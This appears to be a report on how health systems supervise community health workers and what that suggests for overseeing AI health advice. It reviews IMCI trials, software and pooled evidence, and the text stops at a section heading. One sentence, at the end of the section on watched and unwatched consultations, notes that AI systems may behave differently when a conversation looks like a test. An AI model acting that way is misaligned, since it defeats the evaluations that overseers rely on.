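# Human Supervision of AI Health Advice, Modeled on Community Health Worker Systems

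## Community health workers, the algorithms they follow and the people who supervise them

A community health worker (CHW) gives basic health care in their own community after weeks or months of training, without a professional qualification. CHWs treat sick children, test for malaria, hand out contraceptives and send patients they cannot help to a clinic. They mostly work where no doctor can see what they do, so health systems give them written procedures and supervisors who visit them, read their records and take over hard cases. AI systems now give health advice too, often with no clinician reading it before the patient does. Health systems have decades of experience supervising advice from people who are not doctors, and some of their rules may suit advice from machines, depending on how the CHW system works in detail.

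### Why health systems delegate care

The category of CHW is loose. *What do we know about community-based health worker programs?*, by Scott, Beckham and colleagues, covered 122 earlier reviews. It counted as a CHW any non-professional, paid or volunteer, who was based in the community and had less than two years of training, even if only a few hours. The CHWs in those reviews did work ranging from vaccinating children and measuring blood pressure to collecting data and running support groups for people with HIV.

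Distance is a large part of the case for delegating care to community health workers. *Caring for the sick child in the community* (Lucas, 2014), a training manual from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency UNICEF, begins with Lindi, a one-year-old with diarrhoea whose mother fears that she is too weak for the trip to a clinic. Other families stay away because transport and medicine cost too much, because the clinic staff seem unfriendly, or because they do not know that the child needs care. Pneumonia and diarrhoea are common and cheap to treat, yet they killed an estimated 1.17 million children under five in 2021, according to WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024). A 250 mg tablet of amoxicillin, the standard antibiotic for pneumonia, costs about two US cents. A full course for a two-year-old is 20 tablets and costs 44 cents,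 but remote villages lack a person who knows when to give it.

A few weeks of training can teach community health workers (CHWs) to follow an algorithm, though not to diagnose as a doctor does. An algorithm is a fixed sequence of questions and observations in which each finding leads to a set action. It also keeps the job small, and Scott and colleagues report that CHWs do better with a clear role and a limited number of tasks. Algorithms make supervision easier too, because anyone who knows the algorithm can tell whether a CHW followed it, even when two doctors might disagree about a patient's cough.

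*Supervising community health workers in low-income countries* (Hill, Dumbaugh and colleagues, 2014) reports that planners thought remote community health workers needed supervision to link them to the health system and to make up for their short training. Supervision by a formal health worker also gives them standing with their patients and with other health workers.

### A child with a cough

Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) is the WHO and UNICEF algorithm for health centers that see sick children under five. Integrated community case management (iCCM) is a simpler version for CHWs. WHO publishes a chart booklet for health centers, *Integrated management of childhood illness* (2014), and countries issue their own editions, such as the Bhutan Ministry of Health's *Integrated Management of Neonatal and Childhood Illness (IMNCI) Chart Booklet* (2025). CHWs have a shorter booklet,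 WHO's *Caring for the Sick Child* (2011). The breathing thresholds in the example below are the same in the CHW booklet and Bhutan's edition.

In one exercise in Lucas's manual, a two-year-old named Carlos breathes 45 times a minute. Suppose he has been coughing for three days. The CHW starts by asking about cough, diarrhoea, blood in the stool, fever, convulsions, trouble with drinking or feeding, and vomiting. The CHW asks about every item, whatever the caregiver has already mentioned. In another exercise, an aunt reports only a cough, and the CHW learns about three days of diarrhoea by asking.

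The CHW then examines the child, starting with the signs that can be checked only while the child is calm. The first is chest indrawing, in which the lower chest wall pulls in when the child breathes in because pneumonia has stiffened the lungs. It counts as a sign only if the CHW sees it clearly at every breath in. Next the CHW counts breaths for a full minute, starting again if the child moves or cries. The CHW then checks for unusual sleepiness, measures the upper arm with a colored strap that shows malnutrition, and looks at both feet for swelling.

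A CHW must refer a child at once if the child has even one danger sign. WHO's CHW booklet lists eleven: convulsions, inability to drink or feed, vomiting everything, chest indrawing, unusual sleepiness or unconsciousness, a red reading on the arm strap, swelling of both feet, blood in the stool, cough for 21 days or more, diarrhoea for 14 days or more, and fever for the last 7 days or more.

Carlos has none, so his classification depends on his breathing rate. Fast breathing means 50 or more breaths a minute for children from 2 months up to 12 months old, and 40 or more for children from 12 months up to 5 years. Carlos takes 45 breaths a minute, which is fast for his age, and fast breathing with a cough counts as pneumonia. Will, an eight-month-old in the same exercise, also takes 45 breaths a minute, but the algorithm counts that as normal at his age.

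The CHW gives Carlos two tablets of amoxicillin twice a day for five days and helps the caregiver give the first dose during the visit. The CHW also tells the caregiver to seek help immediately if Carlos cannot drink, becomes sicker or has blood in his stool. The CHW sees him again after three days and refers him urgently if he has not improved. If Carlos had had chest indrawing, the CHW would have given a first dose, written a referral note, helped to arrange transport and sent him to the health facility.

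A health center reads the same signs but may do more about them:

| Finding in a child with a cough | CHW, from WHO's 2011 booklet | Health center, from Bhutan's Ministry of Health |
|---|---|---|
| Convulsions, inability to drink or another general danger sign | Begin treatment, refer urgently | Inject antibiotics, refer urgently to hospital |
| Chest indrawing, no general danger sign | Give first dose of amoxicillin, refer urgently | Give amoxicillin for 5 days, see again in 3 days |
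| Fast breathing only | Give amoxicillin for 5 days, see again in 3 days | Give amoxicillin for 5 days, see again in 3 days |
| None of these | Advise on home care, see again in 3 days | Soothe the throat, see again in 5 days if no better |

WHO has since changed the guidance in the second row. In its 2024 guideline, it suggests that CHWs treat chest indrawing themselves, with five days of amoxicillin and follow-up visits, in places with functional CHW programs. It calls this suggestion conditional and the evidence for it of low certainty. WHO therefore adjusts how much a CHW may decide alone as trials come in, and here it made the added authority depend on how well the local CHW program functions.

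A CHW who follows every step of the algorithm correctly will still treat some children who don't benefit. WHO pooled four trials with 7,699 children who had fast breathing and no more serious sign. Amoxicillin lowered the risk of treatment failure by day 14 by 16%, compared with a placebo or no antibiotic. The expert panel accepted that some of these children probably gain nothing from the drug, but nobody can yet identify which ones, and the panel weighed the benefit against the spread of antibiotic resistance. The CHW is not to blame for this unnecessary treatment. Supervisors check whether the CHW followed the algorithm, but trials are needed to find out whether the algorithm itself is good.

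### The parts of a supervision system

The supervisor is often a nurse or another formal health worker from the clinic that receives the CHW's referrals. Hill and colleagues describe other arrangements: programs that promoted good CHWs to supervise their peers, group meetings in which one supervisor sees many workers together, and meetings in Uganda where residents and health workers reviewed the local clinic's performance and agreed on a plan. Group meetings mainly save travel. When a family planning program in Guatemala replaced one of its two yearly individual visits with a group meeting, supervision reached 86% of its target, compared with 60% under the usual scheme.

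Planned supervisory visits ranged from monthly to twice a year in the programs that Hill and colleagues reviewed, but frequency alone is a poor guide to how much supervision workers receive. In a Brazilian family planning program, supervisors spent an average of 6 minutes of each visit discussing the worker's performance and 59 minutes collecting statistics. Hill and colleagues concluded that improving the quality of visits does more than adding visits.

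The CHW fills in a recording form for every sick child, with the age, signs, breathing rate and treatment. From Carlos's form, a supervisor can see that 45 breaths a minute at age two called for amoxicillin and that the CHW gave it. The supervisor cannot tell from the form whether the CHW counted the breaths correctly. Checking that requires watching the CHW count, and Hill and colleagues note that such observation often fails because too few patients turn up during the visit.

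A CHW can escalate a case, passing it to someone with more training or authority, without waiting for a supervisor's visit. The rules require this when a child has a danger sign or has not improved by the third day. Under WHO's booklet, the CHW must also refer any child with a condition that the CHW cannot manage, which leaves room for judgment. Once the child returns from the referral, the CHW follows up at least once a week until the child is well.

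The three-day follow-up gives patients some protection from errors, since a child whom the CHW has misjudged is seen again. How an error affects the worker depends largely on the style of supervision. Supervisors used to rely on inspection and control. Supportive supervision, which Hill and colleagues call best practice, combines observation and record review with feedback, joint problem-solving and teaching aimed at the worker's weak areas. In one Indonesian program, health workers with low vaccination coverage spent one or two weeks training beside a colleague who did better. Supervision often falls short of this. In a Ghanaian study, only 15% of workers felt that their supervisor supported them, and across many countries supervisors lack transport, training and time.

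Researchers carried out fifteen systematic reviews for WHO's *Guideline on health policy and system support to optimize community health worker programmes* (2018), according to its *Web annex*. The sixth recommendation concerns the supervision of community health workers (CHWs). According to a summary by HIFA, a network for sharing health information, it suggests a ratio of supervisors to CHWs that allows regular and meaningful support, adequate training for supervisors, and coaching and mentoring. Kane (2019), in slides on the guideline, adds the use of data and feedback to improve quality. The advice is sensible but based more on experience than on measurement, and WHO makes the recommendation conditional and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Few relevant studies were available. Hill and colleagues found 22 studies of the effects of supervision, two of which concerned CHWs,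 and judged only one of the 22 to be of high quality.

### AI systems that give health advice

Most new AI systems for health advice use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces written answers. A patient describes symptoms to a chatbot, which replies with possible causes, advice on self-care and often a view on whether to see a doctor today. This last part is triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from whom. The chatbot may undertriage, by recommending less urgent care than the condition needs, or overtriage, by recommending more urgent care than it needs. Other systems advise health workers. Last Mile Health, an organization that supports CHW programs in Africa, cites a survey of more than 200 CHWs in 12 countries in which 80% already used AI tools in their daily work, while half had received no training in them or only very brief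 training. After studies found that CHWs managed only about a third of cases correctly, the organization worked with Ethiopia's Ministry of Health to build HEP Assist, a call center where clinical supervisors use an AI tool to talk CHWs through difficult cases. By March 2026, more than 650 CHWs had used it in over 6,700 consultations. The organization reports that 90% of consultations ended in a resolution, but this means only that the CHW got the guidance she asked for and doesn't show that the guidance was right.

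AI health tools can be compared with CHWs because both give advice at a scale that physicians cannot supervise case by case. HEP Assist is still small enough for people to review every call. Its users call about eight times in two months, so the 1,800 CHWs whom Last Mile Health next hopes to equip would make about 14,400 calls in that period. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 1,200 hours, or three to four people working full time. Reviewing a million health conversations a day from a public chatbot at the same pace would take more than 10,000 physicians working eight-hour shifts. Health systems faced a similar shortage when they turned to CHWs, so they limited what the workers may decide alone, set fixed signs for referral and checked some of the remaining cases.

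### Review before and after the decision

In prior review, a qualified person approves each decision before it takes effect. Carlos's CHW would phone a nurse and give the amoxicillin only if the nurse agreed. Prior review can stop an error before it reaches the patient, but every patient has to wait and every case takes up a reviewer's time. It works only if the reviewer checks each decision properly. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough (automation bias), and a long run of correct suggestions gives them little reason to stay alert.

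Retrospective review comes after the decision has taken effect. Suppose the CHW had mistakenly used the infant threshold of 50 for Carlos and sent him home without an antibiotic. A nurse who reads all the forms at the end of the month would find the mistake too late to help Carlos, but could still keep the CHW from repeating it with the next two-year-old.

A sampled audit reviews a selection of past cases against a standard such as IMCI. Its cost depends on the size of the sample, so it remains affordable as the caseload grows, but it can easily miss rare errors. If a share *p* of cases contains an error, and an auditor who recognizes every error reads *n* cases at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of cases contain an error, reading 100 cases gives a 63% chance and reading 300 gives a 95% chance. If only 0.1% do, reading 300 gives a 26% chance. Auditors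 are more likely to catch rare, dangerous mistakes if they choose cases by risk, for instance by reviewing every child who came back sicker.

HEP Assist now uses a form of prior review, in which the AI tool's answers go through a clinical supervisor before reaching the CHW. Last Mile Health promises clinical review that catches the AI's errors before they reach a patient, and in the longer term wants to concentrate oversight where it matters most. Its next step is to give CHWs direct access to the tool. The CHW would then be the only person able to check the AI's answer during a child's visit. CHWs would be asking because the case was hard, and one in six of the CHWs in the survey did not feel confident about when to question or override an AI recommendation.

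## The IMCI trial in Benin and later software that holds workers to the guideline

In 1999, health workers in southeastern Benin correctly classified 7 of 141 children with pneumonia, and no child got a full check for respiratory symptoms. Benin was about to introduce IMCI, with its standard 11-day course and a follow-up visit four to six weeks later. Planners doubted that a course would change workers' practice for long, and feared that a printed recording form for every patient would cost too much. The health ministry and its partners therefore tested a package of further supports in a randomized trial. *Improving pneumonia case-management in Benin* (Osterholt, Onikpo and colleagues, 2009) reports the trial's results for pneumonia. Most of the workers were nurses, with far more schooling than CHWs, but they followed the same kind of algorithm.

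### A trial that ran late

The trial covered two departments with about 1.2 million people. The researchers divided them into two areas of eight communes each and randomly chose one to receive the supports. Once trained, workers there were supposed to receive two supervisory contacts every three months. Their supervisors attended workshops and were supervised themselves. Workers also received a counseling guide, a patient register that replaced the single-use forms, and a certificate of merit at a yearly ceremony. Trained workers in the other area received packets of forms and some supervision on IMCI.

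Survey teams visited health facilities in 1999, 2001, 2002 and 2004. An observer sat silently through each consultation, and a study clinician then examined the child again to establish the correct classification. The analysis covered 1,244 first consultations for an illness. Care improved in both areas, with no significant difference between them.

One reason is that the training courses took four years instead of the planned one. Trained workers saw only 30% of the children with pneumonia in 2001, and still only 80% in 2004. A comparison of whole areas therefore included many children whose health worker had received neither the course nor the supports.

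The researchers also compared workers by the training and supports they had actually received. Across all illnesses, workers with the course and the extra supports gave recommended treatment, meaning treatment that matched IMCI exactly, 27.3 percentage points more often than workers with the course and the usual supports. For pneumonia, the difference was 20.4 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). When other treatments that textbooks consider effective were also accepted, the difference for pneumonia was 19.2 points (p = 0.01). The course with only the usual supports improved the assessment and classification of pneumonia, but the study did not show that it improved treatment.

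This second comparison is weaker evidence than the first. If one area had sent its keenest nurses to the early courses and the other had sent whoever was free, the keen nurses would have done better with or without extra supports. The random draw gave little protection because it involved only two areas, so any existing difference between them would look like an effect of the package. The supports probably helped, but the trial did not establish that they did. Even the best group treated no more than 56% of pneumonia cases correctly.

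### The visits that did not take place

Supervision was central to the package, but supervisors made only 339 of 1,186 planned visits (29%). The first nurses to take the course received an average of 1.6 of the four visits planned over six months (40%), so supervision seems to have become less frequent as the project grew.

The plan made a shortfall likely. Each newly trained worker added eight contacts a year, so the first 32 nurses required 256 a year, and each further course added to the supervisors' workload. Supervisors also faced constraints other than transport. In 2002 a donor supplied five more vehicles for supervision, and a national reform gave supervisors in the communes some control over their budgets, but the project still ended far short of its target.

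Among trained workers, each additional supervision visit in the previous six months was associated with roughly double the odds of recommended treatment for pneumonia (odds ratio 2.1, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.9). On average, a child with non-severe pneumonia had a 39% chance of receiving such treatment, and multiplying the odds by 2.1 would raise that to 57%. However, supervisors may go more often to well-run clinics on good roads, which would produce the same pattern. On the looser standard of treatment, the association disappeared when the researchers assumed that the missing details in incomplete prescriptions were correct, so some of the gain may have been in how fully workers wrote prescriptions. The next section pools trials that assigned supervision at random, which are a better guide to its effect.

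### Where the errors began

Osterholt and colleagues also traced 70 children with non-severe pneumonia through their consultations with trained workers to see where care went wrong. Thirty-six of the children got inadequate treatment. The worker had missed the pneumonia in 23 of these 36, including 19 of the 20 children who got no antibiotic.

Workers missed the diagnosis in 29 children altogether. In about a third of these cases, they left out part of the assessment. In the rest, they asked about the cough and counted the breaths but drew the wrong conclusion, as if Carlos's CHW had counted 45 breaths a minute and written down a common cold. The workers knew the rules, since they averaged 97% on a test with written cases.

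Most of the remaining failures were incomplete prescriptions, which could leave a pharmacist or parent unsure how to give the drug. Only three children got too small a dose. With a breakdown of errors like this, a supervisor can spend a short visit on the two or three steps where most errors occur. An auditor who checked only prescriptions would miss some failures of assessment and diagnosis. Of ten children whose workers neither completed the assessment nor made the right diagnosis, five still got effective treatment, usually for no reason the researchers could identify.

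### Nurses at 15% and nurses at 88%

The averages don't show how much the workers differed. *Predictors of health worker performance after Integrated Management of Childhood Illness training* (Steinhardt, Onikpo and colleagues, 2015) followed the first 32 nurses the project trained in the area with extra supports. The data came from the nurses' own registers, which covered 9,330 consultations in the year after the course. A computer program applied the IMCI rules to the findings each nurse had written down to work out what treatment the child should have had.

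Of the children with a potentially life-threatening illness, 64% got exactly the recommended treatment and 78% got treatment that was at least effective. Individual nurses gave exactly the recommended treatment in 15% to 88% of these cases. In 250 such consultations, the weakest nurse would depart from the guideline about 210 times and the best about 30 times. The poor performers did not improve significantly during the year. If every worker got the same number of visits, supervisors would spend as much time with the best nurse as with the weakest. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend that supervisors concentrate on the weak ones.

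Children with a danger sign most needed correct care but were less likely to get it. Their odds of receiving the recommended treatment were a third of those for other children, which would reduce a 64% chance to about 37%. Nurses often skipped the first treatment due before referral. Anemia was the exception. Children with danger signs got better care for it than other children did, since severe anemia requires only referral.

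Danger signs are also hard for a supervisor to observe in person. They appeared in 2.7% of the consultations, or about seven times a year for each nurse. A supervisor who watches five consultations has a 13% chance of seeing at least one child with a danger sign. The register is a better place to look for these cases, and Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that supervisors review the ones recorded there at each visit.

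In these records, more supervision visits were associated with better care for fever and anemia but worse treatment of pneumonia, possibly because trainers and supervisors were preoccupied with malaria at the time. Like the CHW's recording form, the registers cannot show whether a worker miscounted a breathing rate.

### Watched and unwatched

Direct observation can expose a miscount, but workers may take more care when someone is watching. Rowe, Onikpo and colleagues measured this effect in *Evaluating health worker performance in Benin using the simulated client method* (2012). In 2002, five women took healthy children to health facilities in the trial area and posed as ordinary mothers. Each said her child had had a fever for a day and mentioned diarrhoea and vomiting only if the worker asked. She bought any oral medicines but never let the child take them, and she turned down injections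 and blood tests with excuses about money or her husband's permission. A few weeks later, survey teams openly observed consultations in the same 55 facilities.

Workers detected the pretence in only two of 54 undercover visits. Across 25 measures of performance, they scored a median of 16.4 percentage points higher when openly observed. The gap was 29.7 points for workers with IMCI training and 3.1 for those without it. Trained workers used the IMCI chart booklet in 92% of openly observed consultations and 44% of undercover ones. They established whether the child had had convulsions in 78% of observed consultations and 39% of undercover ones. Rowe and colleagues suggest that trained workers knew what standard the observer expected and felt pressure to meet it, whereas untrained workers had no such standard to meet.

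The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The undercover cases were harder because workers learned of the diarrhoea only if they asked about it, and leaving out the diarrhoea measures lowers the median gap to 12.9 points. Among the 24 workers who took part in both surveys, the gap was 7.8 points. The difference was reversed on one important measure, with trained workers treating fever correctly in 91% of undercover visits and 71% of observed ones. The general direction still agrees with other research, including a Kenyan study of CHWs, cited by Rowe and colleagues, that found the same 16-point difference between observation in a hospital and the CHWs' own records from their villages.

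These results cast some doubt on the Benin trial, which relied on open observation. It probably overstated how well workers usually perform, and it may have overstated the benefit of training, since trained workers improved more when observed. Supervisors can learn what a worker is able to do by watching a consultation, but they need evidence from unwatched consultations to learn what the worker usually does. AI systems pose a similar problem if they behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

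Undercover visits cost about $70 per consultation, compared with $74 for open observation. All the workers should have agreed in advance that such visits might happen, but the team discovered afterwards that 31 of them had never been asked, and it had to seek their consent then.

During the visits, only a third of workers found out about the diarrhoea, and only 9% treated it correctly. Rowe and colleagues propose that guideline writers identify in advance "gateway" tasks such as asking about diarrhoea, because a worker who skips one will get everything after it wrong.

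### Monthly visits in Bangladesh

In Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh, supervisors did keep to their schedule. *Improving and sustaining quality of child health care through IMCI training* (Hoque, Arifeen and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial that randomly assigned 20 health facilities to IMCI or usual care. Project doctors visited each of the ten IMCI facilities every month without notice, stayed for two hours or more, and rarely missed a visit. They read the patient register, checked the opening hours and drug stock, watched the worker treat at least one sick child, and gave feedback on the spot.

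The workers included paramedics, who had four years of training, and family welfare visitors, women with 18 months of training in maternal and child health and family planning. The survey teams scored how completely each worker assessed a child, from 0 to 100. The welfare visitors' scores rose from 21 before the program to 80 in 2003 and 85 in 2005, and the paramedics' scores rose from 25 to 78 and then 85. In the facilities without IMCI, both groups scored about 11 in 2005.

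No one took a refresher course during the study, so Hoque and colleagues credit the visits with keeping the standard up. That is plausible, but the program combined supervision with training and a reliable supply of drugs, and the trial cannot separate their effects. The survey teams observed openly here too, but the workers were used to a doctor watching them every month, so being observed may have changed their behavior less. Even with monthly visits, correct treatment of pneumonia slipped between 2003 and 2005, though the numbers were small, and one welfare visitor performed poorly in both surveys.

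Supervising ten facilities at this pace takes 20 to 25 hours of a doctor's time each month, not counting travel. Hoque and colleagues wonder whether a country as poor as Bangladesh could sustain this nationwide. Government supervisors visited the other facilities infrequently and almost never watched a consultation, even though each sub-district had posts for eight medical officers.

### Tablets in Burkina Faso

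Software can remind a worker of every step at every consultation, which no visiting supervisor can do. In Burkina Faso, the foundation Terre des hommes and the health ministry gave health centers tablets that led nurses through IMCI. The nurse entered the findings, and the tablet displayed the relevant charts for classification, treatment and advice. The program also included a six-day course, team meetings and monthly supervision.

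Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI for assessing and managing*, childhood illness, evaluated the program in eight districts. The districts were to start one after another in random order, so that those still waiting could serve as controls, a design known as a stepped-wedge trial. Because of delays, only four districts started in time. Nurses from the research team observed 2,724 consultations and examined each child a second time. The main results, without adjustment for the order in which districts started, were:

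| Measure | Control districts | Districts with tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment tasks completed | 54% | 79% |
| Checks for danger signs completed | 34% | 95% |
| Children classified correctly, ignoring severity | 73% | 79% |
| Children prescribed everything that the worker's own classification called for | 78% | 77% |
| Children prescribed an antibiotic that they did not need | 23% | 10% |

The benefit shrank at each step from assessment to treatment. After adjustment, the tablets raised the share of assessment tasks completed by 30 percentage points and correct classification by 10 points, but did not improve correct prescription. Workers with tablets asked almost every question about danger signs, but it is less clear whether they recognized more of the children who had a danger sign. Workers identified 12 of 16 such children in the tablet districts and 14 of 25 in the control districts,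 too few children to draw a conclusion.

A tablet can make a nurse enter a breathing rate, but it can't check the count. In both groups of districts, the health workers' counts typically differed from those of the research nurses by about 9 breaths a minute. Some of the difference is real, because a child's breathing changes between examinations. But an undercount of that size would turn Carlos's 45 breaths into 36, below the threshold of 40 for his age, and the software would reach the wrong classification even though it applied its rules correctly. A person still has to count alongside the worker to find such errors.

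Prescriptions had less room to improve, since workers in the control districts already treated malaria and pneumonia fairly well. Drug supply was also a problem. Only 74% of health centers in the districts with tablets had amoxicillin in stock, compared with 90% in the control districts. The clearest gains came in rarer conditions such as dysentery. Treatment of severe illness remained poor. Workers with tablets classified 24 children as having severe malaria or another severe fever, and only eight of them got the full recommended prescription, though this was still better than two of 26 in the control districts.

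The program had the same personnel problems as the one in Benin. A check in July 2017 found that 36% of the workers had changed in the past year and 36% had not taken the course on the tablet. District managers said they lacked the money, vehicles and time for the monthly visits.

Observation probably affected these results as well. Workers in the control districts filled in the paper IMCI form in 68% of observed consultations, but in 2012 workers had used it in fewer than 8% of routine consultations. Workers with tablets used them in 97% of observed consultations, and that figure may also be lower in routine ones.

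### Everyday use in Rwanda

A larger trial in Rwanda gives a better idea of everyday use because its data came from the tablets rather than observers. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, studied ePOCT+, software that guides nurses through the care of children up to age 14. It adds measurements that Rwandan health centers do not normally offer children: blood oxygen, hemoglobin to detect anemia, and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that helps nurses decide whether a child needs an antibiotic. The software proposes diagnoses and treatments, which the nurse may accept or override.

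Sixteen health centers used ePOCT+ from the start. Another 16 continued with routine care for five months and then switched. The researchers allocated the centers by geography and tried to balance them for size and equipment, but did not randomize them. The analysis covered 47,822 consultations for new illnesses between December 2021 and April 2023.

Nurses prescribed antibiotics in 70.5% of consultations under routine care and 24.5% with ePOCT+. After the second group of centers switched to ePOCT+, the rate there fell to 27.5%. These figures leave out the 30% of consultations in which the nurse did not complete the record on the tablet. If all those children got an antibiotic, the rates would be 80.0% under routine care, 43.3% in the centers that began with ePOCT+ and 53.3% in those that switched. Kulinkina and colleagues think the true reduction is probably closer to this more cautious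 estimate. As in Benin, the program appears much more effective among the workers who received or used it than across all patients.

Prescribing fewer antibiotics did not noticeably slow recovery. A week later, 14.0% of children in the ePOCT+ centers and 12.8% in the routine-care centers had not improved or had entered a hospital without a referral, a difference within the limit the researchers had set in advance. But death or hospitalization without a referral was nearly twice as common in the ePOCT+ centers, at 0.66% compared with 0.36%. Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that those centers already had sicker patients, because they found no significant increase when the other centers switched to ePOCT+. Still, the estimated risk was 64% higher after the switch, with a confidence interval from 6% lower to 185% higher, so the result does not rule out harm.

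Nurses rejected about a quarter of the software's proposed diagnoses, and about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were not ones it had proposed. Kulinkina and colleagues think this happened too often to be explained by unusual cases and attribute it to nurses continuing to rely on their own judgment. The rate varied widely between health centers and between nurses, as it had in Benin.

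In the Rwandan project, these nurses had mentoring as well as the tablet. An online dashboard compared antibiotic prescribing across the centers, and project staff reviewed the trends with the clinical teams. In effect, the software did the record review for the supervisors, who could then use their time to ask why one center prescribed so much more than its neighbors. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from this mentoring and how much from the algorithm or the blood test.

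Mentoring and software together do not guarantee a complete examination. The systematic review *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* (2026) describes a randomized trial of ePOCT+ in Tanzania in which observers watched the consultations. Workers checked 46% of 14 important symptoms and signs in the facilities with the software and 26% in those without it. Antibiotic prescribing was 37% with the software and 76% without it, even though workers with the software still skipped more than half of the checks.

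Referral remained the weakest step. With ePOCT+, Rwandan nurses recorded a severe diagnosis, which calls for referral, in 12% to 13% of consultations, up from less than 1% under routine care. Yet they recommended referral in at most 6.6% of consultations. Most of the families they referred never completed the trip. In the centers that began with ePOCT+, the researchers followed up 461 children referred in the first five months, and only 45 had been admitted within a week.

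## How much supervision helps, in pooled trials and among community health workers in Mali

The Matlab project could send a doctor to each of its ten facilities every month. National programs have to spread their supervisors much further. Pakistan has almost 90,000 Lady Health Workers, CHWs who train for 15 months and each serve about 1,000 people, according to UNICEF's *Performance Evaluation Report*. *Does supportive supervision intervention improve community health worker knowledge and practices* (Aftab, Piryani and Rabbani, 2021) describes a plan in which each supervisor has 25 to 30 workers and visits each at least twice a month. That makes 50 to 60 visits a month, or two to three every working day. An older account, *National program for family planning and primary health care Pakistan* (2013), describes 20 to 25 workers per supervisor and one visit a month.

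### Planned visits and actual visits

Aftab and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 61% of Lady Health Workers in Pakistan got no feedback from their supervisors. A more recent project asked some Lady Health Workers to advise parents on early child development, with one supervisor for about 15 workers. Supervisors were meant to join each worker on her home visits once a month. *Can home visits for early child development be implemented with sufficient coverage* (2023) reports that they did so an average of 5.5 times per worker over 24 months, or 23% of the plan. The same project achieved 91% of the plan in India, where each supervisor had about ten workers.

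India's largest group of CHWs are the accredited social health activists, or ASHAs. Each supervisor oversees 10 to 20 ASHAs, according to *Cluster randomized trial of a mHealth intervention "ImTeCHO"*. *Specificity Matters* (2021) reports a survey for a maternal nutrition program in which more than 90% of frontline workers had received supervisory visits. But only about half had been coached on maternal nutrition, and supervisors had joined only a third of the ASHAs on home visits. State and regional managers interviewed for *Barriers in reaching new-borns and infants through home visits* (2022) called the supervision of ASHAs poor and blamed vacant supervisor posts. A local official whose job included checking the ASHAs' forms said too many came in each month to review them all properly.

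Having few workers per supervisor does not guarantee visits either. Ethiopian supervisors had only six to eight health extension workers each and planned to visit monthly. *Assessing implementation fidelity of a community-based infant and young child feeding intervention* (2015) found that 53% of the workers in one region and 34% in another had received a visit in the past month. *Health systems supports for community case management of childhood illness* (2013) found that 28% had in Malawi, and that only 16% of workers there had recently had a visit in which the supervisor watched them treat a sick child.

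Meetings are easier to keep up, at least when CHWs are paid to attend. All 228 CHWs interviewed in one region of Tanzania for *Profile, knowledge, and work patterns* (2015) said they attended the monthly supervision meeting, which paid them $15, about half of their median monthly household income. District and regional supervisors visited less reliably. One group of CHWs had received an average of 1.5 of the three quarterly visits due to them.

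### How the pooled trials measure an effect

Planners need studies with a comparison group to know whether the missing visits matter. The Health Care Provider Performance Review collected such studies from low- and middle-income countries, searching 52 databases and 58 other document collections for work from the 1960s to 2016. Rowe, Rowe and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices*, compared every kind of strategy in the review, from training to financial incentives. Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices*, looked more closely at the 81 studies, from 36 countries, that involved supervision. Both papers cover what health workers do, such as the share of patients they treat correctly, but not whether the patients recover.

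For a percentage outcome, the effect size is the change in the supervised group minus the change in the control group:

effect size = (follow-up − baseline) in the supervised group − (follow-up − baseline) in the control group

Suppose correct treatment rises from 40% to 58% in the supervised clinics and from 42% to 49% in the control clinics. The effect is 18 − 7 = 11 percentage points. Subtracting the control clinics' change removes improvements that would have happened anyway, for instance because a new shipment of drugs arrived everywhere. For undesirable outcomes, such as unnecessary antibiotics, the researchers reverse the sign so that a positive number always means better care.

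Most studies measure several outcomes, so the researchers took the median effect within each study and then the median across studies. A study with effects of −5, 11 and 25 points therefore counts as 11. This stops one very large effect from dominating, but it also hides the outcome that got worse, even if that outcome was the treatment of the sickest patients.

### About ten points for professional staff

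In the main results for percentage outcomes below, the 2018 figures for professional staff are adjusted for differences in setting and baseline performance.

| Strategy | Comparisons | Median effect, in percentage points | Range | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional staff** | | | | |
| Routine supervision alone | 9 | 10.7 | 2.1 to 67.8 | 2022 |
| Audit with in-person feedback, with or without written feedback | 6 | 10.1 | 2.4 to 33.5 | 2022 |
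| Routine supervision added to other measures | 4 | 4.1 | 0 to 7.1 | 2022 |
| Training alone | 78 | 10.3 | −19.9 to 60.8 | 2018 |
| Supervision of any kind plus training | 26 | 18.0 | −2.7 to 67.0 | 2018 |
| Group problem-solving alone | 12 | 28.0 | 5.5 to 61.2 | 2018 |
| Information technology alone | 4 | 1.0 | −2.9 to 15.1 | 2018 |
| **Lay workers** | | | | |
| Training alone | 4 | 2.4 | −1.2 to 9.1 | 2018 |

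An improvement of 10.7 points would raise the share of patients a clinic treats correctly from 40% to 50.7%. That is worth having, but about half the patients would still get the wrong treatment. Audit with feedback, which NHS 111 in England also uses for its telephone call handlers, did about as well as routine supervision. The 2022 paper's explanation is that the two are largely the same activity, since a supervisor who reads a nurse's register and discusses it with her is also doing an audit.

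The two papers seem to disagree about supervision. In 2018, Rowe and colleagues reported a median effect of 14.8 points for supervision alone, but that figure combines routine visits with audits, peer review and other methods. In their statistical model, any strategy starts with an effect of 7.6 points, and supervision adds only 1.0 point. The model therefore predicts an effect of about 8.6 points for supervision alone, compared with about 14 for training alone. It gives little reason to expect much from adding supervision to a program that already does several other things, and the 4.1 points in the table support the same conclusion.

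Group problem-solving, in which staff work out together why care goes wrong and try out remedies, has the most impressive result in the table, a median improvement of 28 points. The median fell to 12.1 points when the researchers included studies that combined group problem-solving with other measures, so 28 is probably too much to expect. The near-zero result for technology is based on four comparisons, all from before the tablet trials in Burkina Faso and Rwanda were published.

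### Why the evidence rates as low

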